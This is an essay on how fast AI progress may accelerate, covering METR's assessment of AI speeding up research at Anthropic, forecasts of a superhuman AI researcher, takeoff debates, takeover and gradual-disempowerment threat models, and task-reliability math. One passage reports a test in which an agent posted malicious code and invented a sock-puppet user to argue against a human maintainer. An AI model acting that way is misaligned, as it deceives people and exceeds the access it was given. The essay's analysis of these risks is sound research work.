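
Until recently, the evidence on self-improving research was mostly about other kinds of software. That changed on 5 November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of task that AI models can complete, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

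METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

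The public can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the details could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica notes that in the published part, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

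Even the shape of the change depends on data from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single step up with the Mythos model and no lasting change of pace. Adding the unreleased models makes the whole trend steeper. We would expect this if the feedback argument is right, but it doesn't by itself show that the trend will keep getting steeper.

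Anthropic has set its own threshold close to this point. Its safety policy applies when overall progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI helped much with research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this condition, and she reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

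AI can start to speed up its own development long before it does all the research. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the chance of a large acceleration before full automation. Six months later, it reported such an acceleration.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra explains. A model's overall ability depends on training compute and software. If the two used to contribute equally, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra estimates that the required software speedup is two to three times. Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. On the simple assumption that these matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress through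 labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is a tenfold speed-up of labour, which she likens to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

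Few outsiders had expected anything like this. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt used the same strict definition of a speed-up, in which people do everything faster, including meetings and thinking. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold speed-up.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) agrees with Greenblatt's doubts. He largely accepted METR's findings at first, but then noticed that a sevenfold speed-up would have strange implications. In Greenblatt's model, it would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. When OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, by Tadepalli's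 calculation. The full effect must be larger, because OpenAI asked them to compare the latest AI with an older model rather than with no AI.

Tadepalli also suggests that progress may have sped up because researchers had more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experiment compute. Doubling experiment compute alone would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli expects the extra compute to matter about as much as AI's help. He adds that Google DeepMind has recently caught up with its rivals in public models, which is odd if better internal AI decides the race.

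Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much computing power its experiments used, though knowing this would settle a good part of the argument. The polls are weak evidence either way, because someone who finishes a week's work in a day will remember that day and may report it as typical.

### Forecasts move to 2027

The AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo, responded within days. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a fictional company automates its own AI research during 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year.

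The group's own forecasts have since moved later and then earlier again. For the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using it for coding, Kokotajlo's median date had slipped to late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he had moved it to mid-2028 by April 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

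In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. From METR's figures, they estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

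Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They acknowledge this and say they haven't yet worked out what went wrong.

They then used the model again, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. But such futures are rare in the model. The true explanation for METR's estimate may be something the model leaves out, in which case they could be a poor guide to what comes next. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. These dates agree fairly well, but several rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own reports, so they aren't independent confirmation.

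Others moved less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" and is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, though in *Research acceleration* (2026) it expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of research activity. Tadepalli also objects to the next step, because AI that can do AI research might still lack the data to master other fields. METR's findings aren't evidence either way on that question.

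### Shorter timelines without an explosion

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes faster progress from an intelligence explosion, which much of the reaction treated as the same thing. AI may soon be able to do all of AI research, and he now expects this considerably earlier than before. He has changed his view only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

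He divides the feedback loop into three stages. Models with higher ECI scores give a company more research labour, more labour increases its total research effort, and more effort raises the scores again. An explosion happens only if the whole loop is strong enough to keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

The evidence has changed Davidson's mind most about the step from ability to labour, since a moderate rise in the score seems to have brought a large rise in useful work. He has moved less on the step from labour to total effort. He argues that a doubling of progress rules out the strongest claims about scarce chips, which implied that extra labour would make little difference. In the formula above, a ρ of −1 would cap any speed-up of research at two, less than the two to three times that Cotra's calculation requires of software, but a cap of four would still fit. He still finds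 it more plausible, as he always has, that chips will become a problem later on.

The quantity r describes the last step, from effort back to ability. He has changed his view of this step only a little, because some of the recent gains seem to have come from progress being easier than people thought, for example in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. He argues that anyone who doubts that AI provided the extra labour should put more weight on this explanation, because something must have made progress faster.

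Tadepalli's explanation avoids that choice. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips for experiments, total effort rose even though no stage of the loop was stronger than people had believed. The explanation would also weaken Davidson's case against the bottleneck, because that case assumes that only labour has accelerated.

Davidson says an explosion "could go either way" and that he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is. He doesn't find this very reassuring. Even if progress never accelerates on its own, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that people could handle that pace.

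## The case that there is no threshold, only gradual change

Davidson's worry about AI research running two or three times as fast doesn't depend on a threshold. People who expect gradual progress disagree about the danger as much as anyone else does. Christiano expects a slightly worse version of each breakthrough to come first, but thinks the whole sequence could happen very quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades and people to stay in charge. Jan Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could gradually lose their influence without any AI seizing power.

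Much of this disagreement is about how long AI will take to change the physical world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried expect AGI within a few years but think it will transform the world only much later. She suggests imagining that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asking how many years of progress, at the old pace, those fields would then make in a year. People may agree about every measurement of AI so far and still give answers as different as two and fifty.

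### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argued in 2018 that somebody would build a very powerful AI before anybody built an incredibly powerful one, because many companies are trying to build powerful AI and a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a good one. He also argued that the less powerful AI would have almost as large an effect, so the most dangerous systems would arrive in a world that AI was already transforming. He expected the gap between the two AIs to last years, rather than months or decades.

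His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth of about 3 percent a year, output takes some 23 years to double. Growth would have to become about six times as fast for output to double in four years, and about five times as fast again for it to double in one.

Even a curve heading for infinity can count as slow on this test. On the simple hyperbola described earlier, each doubling takes half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. The four-year doubling starts eight years before that date and ends four years before it. The one-year doubling starts two years before the date, which is two years after the four-year doubling ends.

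AI Impacts checked the idea against history by looking for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The Middle Ages nearly qualify, because output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before that. They fall short because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and then shrank for a while.

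Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in a published chat. Yudkowsky accepted that every advanced AI would have a precursor, but denied that the precursor had to matter. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but the prototypes weren't just slightly slower aeroplanes. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would lie low, while one that could hide everything might act, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour.

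Yudkowsky also expected laws and slow institutions to hold back the weaker systems. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the delay comes afterwards, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time. On this view, world output could stay close to its trend until an AI could get around such obstacles.

Christiano thought the best argument against his view was that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but very different effects on the world. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, while developers will try to make every AI as useful as possible. An AI at the chimpanzee's stage would therefore be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had still produced a small change to an ape's brain that made a huge range of skills possible at once, and that AI developers could stumble on a similar change.

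The record since then favours Christiano on products. Companies have sold each generation of language models before building a better one, and AI companies' revenue has reached very roughly 0.4 percent of US output, or a little over $100 billion a year. Suppose somebody who expected a sudden takeoff had thought annual AI revenue just before it could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue has now passed four of those six steps without a takeoff, which rules out two-thirds of the outcomes that person expected. A believer in sudden takeoff can fairly reply that the view implies nothing about what earlier AI would earn, particularly if the AI that takes off is of a different kind, but then very little could count against the view in advance.

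But world output is still near its old trend, even though AI can now do things that would have astonished most people in 2021. This fits Yudkowsky's expectations better than Christiano's.

### Ten jumps in the history of technology

Christiano's argument appeals to how technology usually develops, which AI Impacts tried to measure. Its researchers collected inventions that might have caused a jump in progress. For each one, they looked for a measure with a long enough record, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate any jump equaled.

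*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas and describes ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of a clear trend.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
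| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
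| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some famous inventions caused little or no jump in progress. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in syphilis deaths, because earlier treatments were already reducing them. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular for image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

Whether progress shows a jump depends heavily on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. If the table used messages that long, one of its biggest jumps would disappear.

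Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one jump of this size. That share is closer to an upper limit than an average, since the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to have jumps. The forum post *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It supposes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8 percent.

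Before finishing the study, AI Impacts argued that large jumps are so rare that anyone predicting one for AGI needs a special reason. The full results weaken this argument a little, because Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought. On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large, clear jump in any year, or about 1 percent in a decade. But such jumps made up about 14 percent of all the progress the researchers measured. If AI went through a century's worth of progress in ten years, an estimate based on the yearly rate would make a jump look much less likely than one based on the share of progress.

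Sudden changes of slope were common. Fifteen of the trends had one, and in fourteen of those at least one coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discoveries of the 1980s, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

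### Is AI an exception?

People have proposed many reasons why AGI might break the usual pattern, and AI Impacts found none of them convincing. One is that a developer who had trained one AGI could immediately run huge numbers of copies. But all software can be copied, and a new program normally replaces a slightly worse one already running on the same machines, so copying can magnify a jump in capability but not create one.

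Intelligence might also depend on one simple idea, in which case finding it would bring most of the progress at once. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered plenty of simple things without causing jumps in progress. This is only moderately reassuring, because nobody knows whether finding the idea behind intelligence would be like those discoveries.

One reply is that a jump in performance may not bring a jump in value for money. Suppose a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets travelled at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would jump, but buyers would pay much more for the better gun, so value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts notes that nuclear weapons fit this pattern. Their energy for a given weight was thousands of years ahead of the earlier rate of progress, but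 they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same blast.

Yet smooth progress on a measure may not matter much for safety, because the thing people fear can still arrive suddenly. The atomic bomb changed the world in August 1945, whether or not it was a cost-effective way to produce explosions.

### Christiano's three-year warning

On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals and running things as people do today. Anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military.

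When Patel (2026) asked for numbers in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published a week later, Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless developers slow down. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month and to METR's findings about Anthropic.

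These numbers are hard to reconcile with Christiano's 2018 forecast. World output has not doubled since 2022, and a four-year doubling that began today would end in late 2030. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output doubled within the following year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition.

The forecast could still be right if the economy responded slowly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree that AI's abilities are exploding, but call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 or 5 percent a more reasonable guess. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), GDP is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030. At that rate it would double in about five years, which is still slower than Christiano's four-year doubling.

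So an AI able to take over could exist for years before anyone knew the result of the output test. Kokotajlo has objected to the test because he expects the point of no return to come before growth speeds up. Although world output is a good measure of how much AI has changed people's lives, it doesn't reliably show whether people could still stop AI.

The 2026 warning does not require a sudden jump in AI progress. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI goes from being able to do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by their economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes clearly superhuman within another year. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

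### AGI as a non-event

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AGI is not a milestone*, the May 2025 essay that separates ability from power. It builds on their longer *AI as Normal Technology* from a month earlier. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the common picture of AGI is modeled too closely on the Manhattan Project. The people who built the atomic bomb could be certain whether they had succeeded, and its use had immediate consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI, so they conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything in particular.

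Part of the argument is about definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter described AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Nobody can check that in a laboratory, because how well an AI does a job depends on the tools, permissions and colleagues it has. A definition based on exam-like tests is easier to check, but developers can train models to pass the tests without making them useful. People could therefore recognise AGI only after seeing what it did.

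Events have mostly supported this. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, some well-known commentators called it AGI and others saw a modest improvement. Altman's remark that we are already in the singularity didn't resolve the disagreement either. But a development can be important even if it is hard to see from outside. METR had to spend weeks inside Anthropic to conclude that progress there had about doubled.

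### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise is that a technology's effects depend on its diffusion, or spread, through an economy. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory, which took about forty years. *AI as Normal Technology* makes a similar point about generative AI. About 40 percent of US adults had used it by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it helped with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

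Individuals have since taken up AI quickly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. This counts against any claim that people adopt AI slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor mainly claim that businesses take a long time to reorganise, and they still have the stronger case on that point. Patel asked Christiano why AI revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

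The premise is weakest where AI companies use their own models. A hospital needs trials, training and legal approval before it can hand work to an AI, but a company that builds AI can try a new model on its own research the day it is ready. If AI lets researchers do s times as much work in a day, it accounts for 1 − 1/s of the total. Cotra's rough estimate of a tenfold speed-up implies that AI now supplies the equivalent of 90 percent of research labour. Tadepalli's figure of 1.3 for OpenAI, which is probably too low, implies 23 percent. The range is very wide, but even the lower estimate is a large share of the research.

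Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI already automated a significant part of AI research, but they expected human data, computing costs and a tendency to follow fashionable ideas to limit any acceleration. They acknowledged that they could be wrong, that self-improving AI might have some sudden effects, and that the world needs early warning systems for it. They added that definitions of AGI don't capture the danger, because an AI could improve itself without being AGI, or be AGI without improving itself.

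This is a large concession. If the automation of AI research deserves its own alarm, one threshold may matter after all, and Narayanan and Kapoor are objecting to where others place it. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion would agree with them that the label "AGI" is unhelpful.

### Who gives AI its power?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point for human control by distinguishing ability from power. They illustrate the distinction with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. His description begins with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems, then moves on to ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions, which an AI can do only if people let it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under supervision because unsupervised AI is bad for business, and they want regulation to reinforce this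 where necessary.

An AI that can persuade people can use a little power to get more, which can blur the distinction between power it is given and power it takes. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub while trying to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented another user to argue that the code was reasonable. People had given the agent access to the site, but not permission to deceive anyone.

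Access also depends on security. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that can't control who gets hold of its AI can't be sure of enforcing its limits on what the AI may do.

Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly answer that companies can fix both problems. People can limit AI's power, but they may not, and they may have good reasons to hand power to AI even if no AI ever deceives them.

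### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes how that could happen. It observes that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control. Employers and rulers also have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, because they depend on people's work. AI that replaces this work would weaken both kinds of influence.

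In the economy, a firm replaces some of its staff because AI is cheaper, and its competitors follow. Wages become a smaller share of total income, so workers' spending has less influence on what companies make. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. If total output grew by a third over the same period, workers would lose a quarter of their share without, on average, getting poorer (0.45 × 1.33 ≈ 0.60).

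Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and every government relies on people to staff its offices and army. A government that could tax AI companies and use AI for administration and policing would depend less on its citizens' consent. Many oil-rich governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much and are less accountable to them, though political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to the oil.

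Culture could change in the same way. If AI writes most of what people read and provides much of their company, ideas can spread because they hold attention or suit other AI systems, even if they do people no good. The three areas affect one another. Rich AI companies can lobby for looser laws, looser laws let AI take over more work, and people who have grown up with AI advisers may see nothing wrong with that. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could become irreversible without anyone planning it or any single AI trying to take over.

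The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In a decisive risk, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ends or permanently cripples civilisation. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which make one another worse. These harms wear down a society's ability to recover until it collapses under a shock that it would once have survived.

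Her accumulative version still contains a threshold, but it is in society's resilience, and no measurement of AI would show it. For example, an electricity grid that has lost its spare capacity one line at a time may work normally until it fails on the first very hot afternoon. Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't require even that final shock, because people's influence can dwindle without one.

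### Would people notice and correct course?

One objection is that people would see this happening and stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident largely because they think people can choose how they use AI, and history gives this view some support. Industrialisation was brutal for many workers at first, but over several generations workers won shorter hours, safer factories and the vote. AI might make such corrections easier by helping ordinary people understand what governments and companies are doing.

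Noticing a gradual change isn't always enough to stop it. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may likewise fear falling behind its rivals. Each could want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to go first. People may also get used to each change before the next one comes.

The comparison with industrialisation has another problem. Workers could win concessions because strikes lost factory owners money and governments needed workers as soldiers and taxpayers. If AI does the work, a strike costs the owner much less, so the change itself would weaken people's ability to correct its course.

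Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism for gradual disempowerment but don't measure how strong it is, so the likelihood of that outcome remains unclear. People who own shares, vote and control their own AI systems might keep a good deal of influence. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track human influence directly so that a decline would be visible. Tracking would help most if done early, while people could still act on the results.

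Gradual progress therefore doesn't imply safety. It gives people time, but there may be very little of it on Christiano's current numbers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people become less able to use that time as it passes. The history of oil suggests that what a country does before finding it matters a lot. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and its government has remained accountable. Countries that found oil before building stable democratic institutions have often struggled to build them afterwards.

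## How steady progress can produce sudden effects

Smooth progress can also overtake people quickly. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, makes this case with engines in his December 2025 essay *Horses*. Engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries, and people kept using horses for most of that time. Then, Jones writes, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. At 20 percent a decade, engines improved by only 44 percent over those twenty years, so the collapse could happen without a leap in engineering once engines became a better buy than horses.

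The decline was slower than Jones says. According to US government counts, farms had about 19 million horses and mules in 1930 and just under 8 million in 1950, a fall of about 60 percent in Jones's two decades. A fall of nearly 90 percent took about forty years, from a peak of more than 26 million around 1918 to 3 million in 1960. Engines overtook horses at different times in different jobs, and a farmer could keep working the animals he already had.

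How sudden the effect is therefore depends on both how fast the machine improves and how much buyers differ. Suppose the cost of having an AI do a certain job halves every year. If every employer would switch at some price between $40,000 and $20,000, the change takes a year. If some would wait until the price reached $5,000, it takes three years, even though the cost falls at the same rate.

### Fifteen years for one player, fifty for all of them

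Jones's other example is chess, where ratings let us calculate how sudden the change should be. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a win as one and a draw as a half. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Jones says that chess programs have gained about 50 points a year since 1985. The table shows how this affects a person whose rating never changes.

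| Years from parity | Person's lead in points | Person's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 before | 750 | 99% |
| 10 before | 500 | 95% |
| 5 before | 250 | 81% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 after | −250 | 19% |
| 10 after | −500 | 5% |
| 15 after | −750 | 1% |

The program improves by the same amount in every row, but the person loses about 7 percentage points in the year around parity and less than half a percentage point in a year at the top of the table.

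Jones claims that a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 percent ten years later. The Elo formula implies that this change would take about 15 years at 50 points a year. A 90 percent score requires a lead of 400 × log10(9), or about 382 points, and a 10 percent score means trailing by the same amount, so the computer would have to gain about 763 points on the grandmaster. Over the ten years centred on parity, the grandmaster's expected score would fall only from 81 percent to 19 percent.

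Jones's figure of 50 points a year is close to the recorded rate. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a forum post, notes that the Swedish rating list for chess programs began in 1984 with a leader on 1631 points. The leader in July 2020 had 3558, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a gain of about 54 points a year. The starting date is the bigger problem. In the summer of 2000 the program Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against leading grandmasters, so the best programs were already close to parity. A program first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in 2005. That 17-year gap is close to what the formula predicts.

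For chess players as a group, the change took much longer. Ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the best human on record. AI Impacts estimates that programs reached the bottom of that range in 1957 and passed the top in 2006, 49 years later, so they overtook novices decades before they overtook champions. Grace (2015) reported in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range and backgammon programs about two decades. Image recognition programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts (2020).

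These slow crossings are awkward for one of Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee was enormous and the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein tiny, so an AI that took years to cross the first might cross the second in a day. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 essay from Alexander's earlier blog, considers several ways to reconcile this with the record in games. One is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall performance stays within the human range for a long time. Alexander thought this was true of self-driving cars, but was still surprised that the average so often fell within that range.

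Grace gave a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Doubling a chess program's hardware added 30 to 60 points to its rating, whereas she very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300. At that rate, going from beginner to champion would take about seven doublings rather than 35 or more. But her estimate rests on a chain of uncertain correlations between brain size, intelligence and chess skill, and AI may not scale as brains do.

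Sudden effects also don't require an intelligence explosion. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy pointed out in a blog post that computer chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing better AI is like that, it argued, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than a straight line. Even with this steady improvement, chess computers overtook every grandmaster.

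### Small errors in long tasks

Long tasks can produce the same effect without an opponent. Suppose a task has n steps, an AI gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the AI succeeds with probability p^n.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | almost 0 |
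| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising an AI's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent takes it from usually failing a 100-step task to usually succeeding, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. The number of steps an AI can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. For a 50 percent chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 percent.

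An AI can also become more reliable by correcting its own mistakes. If it gets 99 percent of steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do harm, its effective accuracy is 99.9 percent. Better checking could therefore make a class of long jobs feasible even if the AI gets no better at doing each step the first time.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the formula to argue that short tests can make progress look as if it is slowing. They then tested how far models depart from the formula. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, showed it one word per turn, and asked it to keep a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without written reasoning, had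 less than a 50 percent chance of having made no mistakes.

Part of the reason was that accuracy fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes on later ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. When all the steps had to be done in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without reasoning first, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. The best model Sinha and colleagues tested, GPT-5, could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, against 432 for the runner-up. A single change of method can therefore lengthen the tasks AI can do far more than a steady fall in errors would.

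### Do agents have a half-life?

Real jobs don't come in equal steps, so the philosopher Toby Ord used time instead. In METR's tests, the length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80 percent of 19-minute tasks, approximately. It would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks shorter than a minute.

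The model fitted METR's early results quite well, but not perfectly. It predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. The model also underestimated how well people do on long tasks. People completed half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6 percent of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent.

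Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that allows the failure rate to change during a task. The chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets how long a task the agent can handle. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, failures become rarer as the task goes on, so an agent that gets past the start does better than its early failures suggest. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026.

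This matters most for work that has to be reliable. With a constant failure rate, the tasks an agent completes 99 percent of the time are about 1/70 as long as those it completes half the time. With κ at 0.6, they are about 1/1,200 as long. If task length doubles every seven months, METR's first estimate, going from 50 to 99 percent success on a given task would take under four years with a constant failure rate and about six with κ at 0.6. The six-year estimate is shaky because METR's own curve fits the data about as well and, by Ord's calculation, gives a length for the 99 percent tasks about twenty times that from Hamilton's formula.

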